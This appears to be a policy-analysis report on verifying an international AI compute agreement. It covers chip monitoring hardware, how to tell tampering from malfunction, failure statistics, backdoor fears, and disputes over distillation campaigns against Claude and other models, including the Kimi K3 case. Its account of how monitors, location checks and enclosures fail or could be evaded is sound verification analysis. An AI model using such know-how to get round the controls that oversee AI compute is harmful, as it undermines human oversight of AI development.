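Missing chips are a shorter-lived problem than missing plutonium, because chips wear out. The main isotope in weapons plutonium has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a gap in a plutonium account can worry governments indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that an AI chip typically lasts three to six years. If an agreement stopped new smuggling, most of the chips that had entered China by 2025 would have failed or become obsolete by the early 2030s. But the hidden chips would be most useful in the agreement's first years, when the registry would be least reliable.

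Chips are also reusable. A bomb uses up its plutonium, but 29,000 H100s that finish one forbidden run can start another the next day. Even if a verifier can account for every chip at the end of the year, some may have been away for 100 days and then returned. Annual stocktaking is much too infrequent to catch this, and random spot checks would work better.

Eight kilograms of plutonium are equally dangerous whether they come from one plant or ten, but how chips go missing matters more because they have to work together, and training across scattered sites wastes computation. Somebody may have built a cluster with 29,000 chips that disappear from one shipment, while bad paperwork is the more likely explanation if they disappear in ones and twos from thousands of owners. A single cluster of 29,000 H100s would also be hard to hide. Each chip can draw 700 watts, and a data center uses roughly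 twice as much power as its chips alone, so the site would need about 40 megawatts. The 290 chips needed for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would use only about 400 kilowatts, which many ordinary commercial buildings could supply.

The parties could also disagree about how to measure computing power. Plutonium can be measured in kilograms, but an H100-equivalent depends on which kind of performance is being compared. Epoch AI counts operations in an 8-bit format, while the MIRI draft refers to the 16-bit format. Measures that also account for memory and the links between chips can give quite different results. Epoch AI estimates that in the year to mid-2026, the world's computing power grew 2.6-fold, but its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. Two governments with identical lists of serial numbers could therefore report different totals unless they agreed on a conversion table for every type of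 chip and updated it as new ones appeared.

The significant quantity of plutonium has stayed at 8 kg for decades, but the number of chips that matters will shrink as algorithms become more efficient. At the threefold yearly gain in the MIRI paper, work that takes 29,000 H100s today would take about 1,100 after three years. A gap that inspectors reasonably wrote off as lost spares in the first year could be large enough to matter by the third, so they would need to keep unexplained cases on file and reopen them as the threshold fell.

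## Telling tampering from malfunction in monitoring hardware

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are devices in or attached to AI chips that report how the chips are working or limit what the chips can do. If they were reliable, a verifier would depend much less on paper registers and outside estimates. But these devices can also break on their own, so when one stops working, the verifier has to judge whether someone attacked it.

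### Three kinds of device

The simplest mechanism is a signed usage report. The chip records readings such as its power draw, then signs them with a private key, a secret number stored inside it. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the report came from that chip and that nobody has altered it since. Advanced AI chips already contain keys that prove their identity, but nothing similar protects the readings. Monfared and colleagues point out that whoever controls the computer around a chip can reset, forge or suppress its counters, and that even the H100 has no sealed log. Rahman and Tajdari, whose training classifier relies on such readings, say the classifier would need a protected path for reading the counters, signatures on the data in transit and a check at start-up that the monitoring software is genuine.

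Location checks measure how long a chip takes to answer. A server at a known place sends a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip whose reply reaches a server 10 milliseconds after the server's request is within 1,000 km of it. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version of this location check has worked on H100s. They estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the server network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The check works only once chips are installed and online.

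The most ambitious mechanism is a secure processor that watches or controls the AI chip from inside a tamper-responding enclosure. If someone tries to open the enclosure, it erases the processor's keys or disables the chip. Similar devices already protect bank transactions. According to IBM's *A Synopsis of z Systems Crypto Hardware*, the company's security cards wipe their keys in response to probes, radiation and manipulated power or temperature. The AI version is still a proposal, and heat is one obstacle. One of IBM's cards draws at most about 23 watts, while an H100 can draw 700. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a simpler tamper-evident enclosure, which only reveals that someone has opened it. That could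 be enough for chips that inspectors can visit.

Verification pilots began in 2026, and Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes two of them. Amodo, an engineering firm, is building a system on a rack of H200s to check work by re-running it. Lucid Computing, a startup, has put monitors on racks of H100 servers for a government-funded team to attack, which will publish the failures as well as the successes.

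### Innocent causes of a suspicious reading

A monitor may go silent because of a software fault. Google Cloud's *Known issues* warns that two firmware faults in Nvidia's B200 chips can stop the standard status command from responding. One sign of the problem is that the machine has run for more than 65 days without a restart, so Google recommends resetting the chips at least every 60 days. A company that switched on thousands of B200s in one morning could lose contact with many of them at around the same time two months later.

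A lack of warning signs before a failure is not suspicious either. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) found that many chips at a German computing center showed normal temperature, power and utilization until they abruptly dropped out.

Monitors can also report impossible readings. In a location test described in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), one of 169 probes gave a round-trip time that would have required a signal faster than light, probably because the probe's operator had registered it in the wrong place.

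A technician can destroy a key by accident, even though a destroyed key looks most like the result of an attack. IBM warns that removing battery power from its 4767 security card erases the protected memory and leaves the card permanently inoperable. Thales' *Security in Operation* describes a security module that shuts down whenever temperature or voltage leaves the normal range, so a broken cooling fan could trigger a shutdown.

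A monitoring system's rules partly determine how many honest owners are punished. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) simulated a location check that uses a 5G radio inside the chip's package. The simulation set the time limit so that 99.9 percent of replies from honest owners' chips would pass. All replies that traveled through an extra 300 km of fiber failed. But a rule that erased a chip's key after a single late reply would have disabled 11 of 20 honest owners' chips within 1,000 checks.

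They therefore replaced erasure with short leases. The chip can compute only while it holds a current lease, and a late reply merely pauses it until the next successful check. The verifier flags a chip if nine of its last 1,000 replies were late. If delays on untampered chips are independent, such a chip would be flagged about once in a million sets of 1,000 checks. With one check a minute on 10,000 chips, there would be at least five false flags a year. Delays would not be independent if many chips shared a congested base station. The simulation did not test this, because it had only one chip per station and no other traffic.

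An identity check may also mistake a chip for a different one. Because the keys that identify chips can be stolen, *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) tests a way to recognize chips by small manufacturing differences. A program makes parts of the chip race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it differs between chips. The program matched 98.8 percent of runs to the correct chip among 24 H200s, and 100 percent when it used the better of two runs. Tee and Happel have not yet tested whether the fingerprint survives years of use, transport or a change in temperature, so a mismatch could mean that someone swapped the chip or that the same chip was running hot. At the single-run error rate, a check of 10,000 honest chips would produce about 120 mismatches.

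### How often AI hardware fails

Failure rates vary widely depending on what counts as a failure. The lowest figure in the table below is a replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite from an American supercomputing center. The highest comes from Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), which recorded every kind of failure on a Korean cluster in late 2025. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) counted interruptions to a large training job at Meta. The last row gives Meta's older Llama 3 data for comparison.

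| Chips | What counts as a failure | Reported rate | Failures per 1,000 chips a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,056 A100s and H100s | A chip needs replacing | 0.45% a year | 4.5 |
| About 32,000 at Meta | The training job stops | 2.3 per 1,000 servers a day | 105, with eight chips per server |
| 504 B200s | Any recorded failure | 17 in 55 days | 224 |
| 16,384 H100s at Meta, 2024 | The training job stops | 419 in 54 days | 173 |

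Permanent failures are rare in these data, but temporary ones are common. Some operators have fared worse. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month at IBM, where many machines needed repair by the manufacturer.

Meta's engineers listed only seven of their 678 interruptions, or 1 percent, as having an unknown cause. But they needed investigations lasting from several hours to several days to trace 37 interruptions caused by corrupted numbers to seven machines. They also had complete access to their equipment, which a foreign inspector would not have.

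### Eight failures in one day

Nobody has yet run treaty monitors on thousands of chips, so their failure rate is unknown. At an assumed 5 percent a year, a site with 10,000 monitors would lose 500 a year, or about 1.4 a day. If the failures are independent, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly k failures in a day:

probability of k failures = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

Here λ is the daily average, 1.37. Adding the probabilities for eight or more failures gives 0.00009, or one day in about 11,000. Such a day should occur by chance roughly once in 30 years.

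A government that sees eight monitors fail in one day may conclude that only sabotage could explain it. But that compares sabotage with coincidence and leaves out shared causes. Suppose the government had expected 0.05 attacks of this size a year. Coincidence would produce 0.034 such days a year, so if these were the only two explanations, the chance of an attack would be 60 percent. Now suppose that a bad update, a cooling failure or some other shared cause knocks out eight monitors in a day once a year on average. The chance of an attack falls to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.034 + 1), or about 5 percent. (The attack and shared-cause rates are invented.)

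Real failures do cluster. At Meta, a fatal firmware fault in storage drives helped raise one category of failure from a negligible share of all interruptions to 18 percent. *The Economics of Spatial Coordination in Critical Infrastructure Investment* (2025) cites research linking chip failures to the chips' position and cooling. Lablup found that three of its 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators took a server out of use, compared with about 5 percent if these withdrawals had been spread evenly. Operators sometimes withdrew servers as a precaution.

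The verifier should therefore check what the eight monitors have in common. If they run the same new firmware, and monitors with that firmware also failed in other countries, the update is the likely cause. If they have different firmware and cooling, but all guard chips rented by one customer, sabotage becomes much more plausible. Releasing updates to 1 percent of monitors first would limit the damage from a bad one and leave a comparison group, but it would also delay urgent security fixes.

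### Broken seals and missing footage

Nuclear inspectors use the term continuity of knowledge for an unbroken record that material or equipment has stayed as they last saw it. The IAEA maintains this record with seals and with cameras in tamper-indicating housings. Inspectors treat a broken seal as an anomaly. They ask the operator what happened, examine the seal, review any camera footage and, if doubt remains, measure the material again. Where measuring again would be very difficult, the IAEA can use two devices that fail in different ways, such as a seal and a camera.

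This approach fell short in Iran. The IAEA had four cameras at a workshop in Karaj that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. From February 2021, Iran let the cameras record but withheld the footage. Saboteurs attacked the workshop that June, and Iran removed the cameras. Inspectors later found one destroyed, with its memory unit missing, and another badly damaged.

The attack was real and could explain a wrecked camera, but the missing memory was harder to explain, and IAEA head Rafael Grossi publicly expressed doubts about it. Iran refused to let the agency install new cameras for months, saying it was investigating whether the attackers had used the old ones. Grossi called that idea absurd. In December 2021, Iran accepted replacements after the IAEA agreed to let Iranian officials examine a sample camera. Six months later, it removed 27 IAEA cameras across the country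 during a wider dispute. The IAEA has since reported that it lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's centrifuge production and could not restore it.

A gap in chip monitoring would be more like the gap at Karaj than like a broken seal on a storage drum. Inspectors could recount the chips afterwards, but they couldn't measure what the chips had computed during the gap.

### What narrows the doubt, and what it costs

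Repair deadlines limit how much unmonitored computing an owner can do during an outage. If each of the 500 failures a year leaves one H100 unmonitored for two days, the total is 24,000 chip-hours. Even a run at the MIRI draft's post-training limit takes 56,000 chip-hours on H100s running at half their peak speed. An owner who used every outage for forbidden training would still fall short, so the verifier would not need to know why each monitor failed.

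An outage across the whole site is far more serious than individual monitor failures, because ten thousand H100s could reach the post-training limit in under six hours and the Strict Threshold in 56 hours. Deadlines should therefore get shorter as more monitors fail. Most software faults could be fixed quickly enough, since the median downtime on Lablup's cluster was 1.9 hours with automatic recovery and 3.3 hours with manual recovery. Broken parts take longer to fix. An agreement could require chips to stop until their monitors work again. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost this site about $48,000 a year for individual failures, but a two-day fault in all the monitors would cost $960,000.

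**Redundant sensors** make a complete loss of monitoring much rarer. With two monitors per chip, the same failure rate and two-day repairs, both monitors on a chip would be down at the same time only about once every four years across the whole site. This requires twice as many monitors and 1,000 repairs a year instead of 500. The calculation also assumes that monitors fail independently, so the two should have different designs, such as a reporting device on the chip and a separate electricity meter. A cheaper way to protect cameras, suggested by Avellar and Grunewald, is to place each one in view of another, so that anyone who interferes with it appears in the other's footage.

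Sealed spares let the operator replace a failed monitor quickly without choosing the replacement. If monitors were separate modules costing $1,000 each (an assumption), replacing 500 a year would cost $500,000. If they were built into the chip's package, each replacement would require a new chip, and 500 would cost about $16 million at 2025 H100 prices. Inspectors would also have to check that the equipment works. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged smuggling scheme in which inspectors were shown non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers.

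**Forensic return** means sending failed units to a laboratory, which may be able to distinguish drill marks from heat damage. Avellar and Grunewald propose a related system for export controls, in which owners must deliver randomly chosen chips to an American embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours. The offices would need secure storage and trained staff, and a stock of reserve chips could keep the owner's servers running. At an assumed $2,000 per examination, examining 500 failed monitors a year would cost $1 million. The owner would also have to hand a foreign laboratory a device that had been close to its secrets. A tamper-responding enclosure may erase the evidence along with the keys, so a separate log of temperature, voltage and movement that survives the erasure would help investigators.

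If an agreement treats every unexplained outage as a breach, the accuser doesn't have to prove sabotage, and the owner has a strong reason to keep good records. But if investigators failed to explain 1 percent of outages, as at Meta, an honest site with 500 outages a year would average five breaches a year. An allowance would make the rule fairer. If the agreement tolerated 12 unexplained outages a year and counted each shared fault as one outage, this site would exceed the limit by chance about once in 500 years. The agreement would also need to cap the outages' total chip-hours, because one long outage across the site could hide more training than hundreds of short ones.

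### The fear of a backdoor

The monitored state may suspect that the device is itself a weapon. In July 2025, shortly after Washington agreed to let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip in China, the Chinese internet regulator summoned the company to explain the alleged risk of backdoors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to track, enter or disable a device. The regulator cited American calls for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no evidence of any, but Chinese authorities still discouraged companies from buying H20s. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reports that, according to Reuters, software experts consider it possible to verify a chip's location without weakening its security.

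Events since then have given Chinese officials reason to give future denials less weight, although none of these events is evidence that the H20 had a backdoor. In December 2025, Nvidia presented its new monitoring software as optional and read-only, and said its chips had no tracking hardware or kill switches. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays a congressman's account that the company had privately called mandatory tracking feasible, while its trade association called it "potentially infeasible". IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies the identity and location of chips for audits by the US Commerce Department.

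Some proposed monitors would, by design, allow the remote shutdown that Beijing fears. In the system that Rajaraman and colleagues designed, a chip stops computing when the verifier stops issuing leases. If the United States alone controlled the leases, it could shut down Chinese data centers in a crisis. If both governments had to agree before a lease could lapse, China could keep its chips running after a violation by refusing to agree. A neutral body could issue the leases, but both governments would have to trust it and its computers.

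This fear also creates ambiguous evidence. A government worried about backdoors may refuse firmware updates, filter the monitor's messages or open a few units to look inside. These are reasonable precautions, but they look like tampering to the other side. The agreement could provide a legitimate way to investigate, as the IAEA did when it offered Iran a sample camera. For example, the monitored state could choose 100 units at random from a delivery of 10,100 and take them apart. If 3 percent of the units had been altered, it would have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one. The dismantled units would cost $100,000 at the assumed $1,000 each. But even a careful examination might miss a backdoor in the chip's circuits or one that arrived later in a software update. The monitored state would therefore also need to inspect each update before installing it, which would slow the repair of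 genuine faults.

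## Explaining a rival's sudden gain in capability

Anyone can test a released model, and a surprisingly good one may lead a government to suspect training that no monitor saw. The reasoning goes like this:

1. The rival's new model is far better than its earlier ones.
2. The computation that the agreement allows could not have produced it.
3. Therefore the rival did some of the training in secret.

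The first premise is the easiest to check, although test scores can be misleading. Developers choose which results to publish, the test questions may have been in a model's training data, and a model may score higher only because it reasons for longer. Independent testers with new questions can resolve most of these doubts.

The second premise depends on how little computation a skilled developer would need, which outsiders can estimate only roughly. Even if the developer could not have built the model alone within the cap, it may have taken the missing ability from someone else's model by distilling it or stealing its weights.

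### Better algorithms

Researchers often combine chips and methods in one quantity:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Physical compute is the size of the training run in FLOP. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability the developer gets from each operation, compared with a starting year. If efficiency triples every year, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP takes a ninth as much two years later, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

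The threefold figure from the MIRI paper is quite uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) studied models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This is equivalent to a 2.8-fold gain per year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. The table shows the training compute needed to match a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP at the start.

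| Yearly gain in efficiency | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 5.3-fold | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 6.7 × 10²³ |

Suppose an agreement caps training at 10²⁵ FLOP, and two years later a rival releases a model as good as one that originally took 10²⁶. If training efficiency improved at the slow rate, the rival must have used three times the permitted amount. At the threefold rate, it exceeded the cap by 11 percent, which is far too little to support an accusation. At the fast rate, it needed only about a third of the permitted amount.

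A single developer can also deviate far from the trend. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released in July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. DeepSeek-V3, released five months later, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ and beat Llama on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek published. Five months of progress at the threefold rate would explain a 1.6-fold reduction in compute, but the actual reduction was more than elevenfold. An analyst who trusted the trend would have concluded that DeepSeek was hiding about 86 percent of its training compute. Much of the difference has a public explanation. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, whereas Llama uses all 405 billion.

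The efficiency estimates by Ho and colleagues also rely on data that end before developers began training models to reason at length, so they omit any gains from that training. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that most of the efficiency gains since 2012 came from a few changes that help large runs much more than small ones. A developer restricted to small runs may therefore improve more slowly than the headline rate, which would make a sudden gain under a strict cap somewhat more suspicious.

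Falling prices for using language models are a different trend from rising training efficiency. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark, with a median of 50. Prices also fall because chips improve, vendors switch to smaller models and competition cuts profit margins. If an analyst mistook the 50-fold figure for the yearly gain in training efficiency, a capability that once took 10²⁶ FLOP of training would appear to need only 4 × 10²² FLOP two years later, and almost any model would appear to have been trained without cheating.

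Better algorithms would only partly excuse a sudden gain under the MIRI draft, because of its research ban. Developers could still apply methods they knew before the ban. A gain too large for those methods to explain would point to a breach, but the breach might be forbidden research rather than a forbidden training run.

### What distillation can add

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, called the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, on the answers. The student learns from worked solutions instead of finding them by trial and error. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists four uses for a teacher: writing new training data, supplying step-by-step reasoning, cleaning existing data and grading the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. Companies routinely distill their own large models into cheaper ones.

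Distillation can take much less computing than reinforcement learning. Alibaba's technical report on its Qwen3 models (2025) compares the two methods on a model with 8 billion weights. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 55 to 68 percent and took about 17,900 chip-hours. Distillation raised it to 74 percent and took 1,800. But Alibaba owned the teacher model and could see the probability it gave to every possible next token, which an outside customer usually can't. The comparison also leaves out the computing used to train the teacher.

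The best evidence on the scale of unauthorized distillation comes from the companies whose models were targeted. In February 2026, Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

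Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimates that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. CNAS compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used to fine-tune its R1 model, and argues that even a third of the total would be larger by orders of magnitude. A third would be about 8 to 21 times larger, and the exchanges were far from equally split. At Lambert's estimate of tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's share comes to 1.4 billion to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning data, and Moonshot's comes to 32 billion to 85 billion.

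These are large amounts for fine-tuning but small ones for pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in 2025, was pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Distillation on the February scale could therefore improve a finished base model a great deal, but the developer would still need the chips to build one. Later campaigns may have been much bigger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, or roughly 1.4 trillion to 3.8 trillion tokens at the same ratio.

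Nobody has published a measurement of how much distillation contributed to a frontier model. CNAS explains that measuring it would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores are also ambiguous. Chinese models come closer to American ones in coding and science than in abstract puzzles. This may be because coding and science skills are easier to distill, or because Chinese companies put their limited resources into the most useful skills. Anthropic reports that distillation delivered significant gains in its own research with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it gives no figure and has a commercial interest in the answer.

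Washington treats unauthorized distillation as theft, but a government accused of breaching a training cap could cite it as a defense. It might say that its companies had trained their model on a foreign model's outputs and that their own runs were within the limit. Their model might look much the same if they had instead distilled a secret domestic model whose training had breached the cap.

### Stolen weights

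A rival could also steal a copy of another developer's weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fit on a one-terabyte portable drive. The rival could then run the model without training it, gaining capability suddenly with no missing chips, unusual power readings or suspicious customer accounts. Fine-tuning could change the model's style and some of its skills using a tiny fraction of the compute needed to train it.

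The American accusations described below concern distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, rather than theft of weights. Companies have spent heavily on protecting their weights, but CNAS points out that distillation avoids those defenses entirely. A victim of weight theft would also have better evidence than a victim of distillation, because it could compare the suspect model with its own.

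### DeepSeek in 2025

DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, rivaled OpenAI's best public model on several tests. DeepSeek had earlier reported that training V3, the model underneath R1, cost about $5.6 million in chip time. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in one day as investors wondered whether AI needed so many chips. Some observers credited better methods. OpenAI said it had seen signs of distillation, meaning that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. The head of an American data company suggested that DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips it couldn't talk about.

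The published methods allowed a rough check of the claimed cost. V3 has 37 billion active weights per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At 6 operations per weight and token, that comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. At full rated speed, those hours would provide about 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The chips therefore needed to run at about 33 percent of their rated speed, which is ordinary, so the claimed cost was plausible for the final training run. As DeepSeek had noted, that cost excluded earlier research and experiments, so it did not show how many chips the company had.

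DeepSeek told the journal *Nature*'s reviewers in 2025 that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It conceded that the base model had been trained on web pages, which would have included AI-generated text. Other researchers soon reproduced the basic reinforcement learning method on smaller models. Their results made better methods a more credible explanation for R1's capability, but didn't rule out some distillation as well.

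The US government returned to the case in September 2026 with a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies call the $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. They say DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But at least eight of the 12 were released after R1, and three of those, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were not released until August and September 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, since DeepSeek updated both during 2025. In that case we can learn little from the list about the models that caused the shock.

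### The Kimi K3 dispute

By mid-2026 the US and Chinese governments had been arguing about distillation for months. In April, a White House memo accused actors based mostly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" against American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry called the charge groundless the next day. In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of the largest campaign yet against Claude, using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Caixin Global (2026). A former head of a Chinese research institute responded that Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder", according to Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026).

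Moonshot, a Beijing startup, unveiled Kimi K3 in mid-July. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, and Moonshot said it was competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and substantially outperformed OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) reported that one independent ranking put it first. American technology shares fell, as they had after R1.

Kratsios, the White House science director, made the formal accusation in a social media post on July 22. He alleged that Moonshot had distilled Fable on a large scale to build K3. He also alleged that it had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which US rules bar from sale to Chinese companies, and "has accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models" (quoted in Stan (2026), *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*). Kratsios stated the access as fact but hedged about its purpose. Without the number of chips and the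 hours they ran, nobody could estimate the size of a training run from his claim. Li (2026), in *Kimi K3 under fire, Part 1*, reports that the US government was investigating both allegations.

Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reports that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3, and that researchers disagreed about whether the release dates allowed it. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) describes how some AI experts called the accusation "political" and "reckless", and pointed out that copyright doesn't cover a model's output. It also quotes a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, who wrote that Fable had become public on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that Moonshot had trained a frontier model in a record 15 days. Outsiders probably couldn't examine the weights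 yet, since Moonshot was expected to make K3 public only by July 27, according to The News International's *US accuses China's Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic Fable* (2026).

Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026) reported that Washington threatened sanctions anyway. American companies did not all support the accusation. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation* reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called K3 "pretty good" and declined to confirm that Moonshot had used distillation to build it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, praised Chinese open models and published a letter, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft and others, urging officials not to confuse legitimate distillation with unauthorized data collection.

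On September 8, the three American agencies gave more detail, alleging that Moonshot had extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3 and that the Chinese government probably knew about such campaigns. They also listed GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI releases for anyone to use, among Moonshot's sources. China's Commerce Ministry answered the next day that the allegations were groundless and lacked a legal basis, that developers everywhere use distillation, and that China would retaliate against any measures based on them. Chen and Li (2026) note in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the ministry had said in July that many American companies distill Chinese models. The ministry thus both denied the conduct and claimed it would have been acceptable anyway. This reply is hard to test because it doesn't commit China to any account of how Moonshot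 built K3.

Anthropic's September report attributes over 23 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to Moonshot. It says Moonshot secretly passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude, showed those customers Claude's answers, and saved at least some of the exchanges to train its models. This is the most detailed public evidence against the company, but it doesn't confirm the White House's central claim, because the report's account of the Moonshot case names Claude Opus, an older line of models, and doesn't mention Fable. The 23 million is also an upper limit on the training data collected, since some of the exchanges may only have served customers.

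OpenAI followed on September 30, linking a core part of a distillation campaign to people associated with Moonshot. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company offered no hard evidence of the link. OpenAI thought the aim was to improve Moonshot's models, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026). *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* (Downing, 2026) reports that the campaign used 4,000 accounts to make 16,000 attempts to extract hidden reasoning. That is less than a thousandth of the number of exchanges Anthropic counted, far too few to explain K3 even if every attempt had succeeded.

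The accusations from Anthropic, OpenAI and the government overlap. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the American companies were sharing information about such campaigns, and the government had also been consulting them. Three independent accusations, each with a likelihood ratio of 5, would multiply the odds by 125, but if all three relied on the same account data, they would multiply the odds by little more than 5.

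The public evidence makes it likely that Moonshot trained on a large volume of Claude's outputs. The case that Fable's outputs went into K3 is weaker. The case that Moonshot trained K3 on restricted chips in Thailand is weaker still, because it depends mostly on information that the US government has not published.

### What each kind of evidence shows

| Evidence | Distillation | Better algorithms | Hidden compute |
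|---|---|---|---|
| Account logs | Strong on who collected outputs, weaker on their use | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Similar outputs | Moderate, with several innocent explanations | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Release timing | Can exclude a teacher from early training | Weak | Weak |
| Published methods | Weak, since developers can leave it out | Strong if others reproduce the result | Shows what the declared run needed, not what else ran |
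| The weights | Weak without a planted mark | Show the design, but not the whole method | Help set a rough size for the run |

Anthropic based most of its case on account logs. It matched network addresses and payment methods, and found that details in some requests fitted the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Such records can identify a customer well, but they don't show how the customer used the answers, which may be to write software, test its own model or serve its users. Anthropic says that Zhipu, another Chinese developer, used most of one batch of 3 million exchanges to clean data it had already collected. Only someone inside the company can easily show which data went into a particular training run.

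It is easy to find similar outputs from two models but hard to tell what caused them. Users have seen Moonshot's model, Kimi, introduce itself as Claude. Kimi might have learned this by being trained on Claude's answers or from web pages that quote Claude. But if Moonshot was forwarding requests to Claude, those users might have been talking to Claude itself. Anthropic says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. A tester who compared the two models through Moonshot's service could have been comparing Claude with itself, so tests of a model's origin should run downloaded weights on the tester's own machines.

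Similarity between two models would be much more informative if the developer of the original had watermarked it. Developers can do this by giving a model's word choices a slight statistical bias that readers don't notice. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned other models on watermarked text and could detect the bias in them even when only 5 percent of the training text was watermarked. However, a developer has to add the watermark before the dispute begins, and watermarked text on public websites could end up in an innocent company's training data. The American agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers so that the data is less useful to them. Alterations unique to one group of accounts might also serve as proof.

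Pretraining a model of K3's size takes far longer than Xian's 15 days, so Fable could have had little influence on that stage if it was unavailable earlier. But a company can collect answers and fine-tune on them quickly. Anthropic saw MiniMax redirect nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release. At the average rate Anthropic reports for Moonshot from May to July, 15 days would yield about 3.75 million exchanges, or 35 billion to 94 billion tokens by Lambert's ratio. Training a model the size of Kimi K2 once on even the larger amount would take about ten hours on 1,000 H100s at half speed. The dates are therefore compatible with late fine-tuning on Fable's answers, but they don't show that it happened.

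Published methods are the best evidence that a rival's gain came from better algorithms. If other laboratories follow those methods and get a similar gain, cheating is no longer needed to explain it. A failure to reproduce the gain proves much less, because developers often leave out data and small tricks for commercial reasons.

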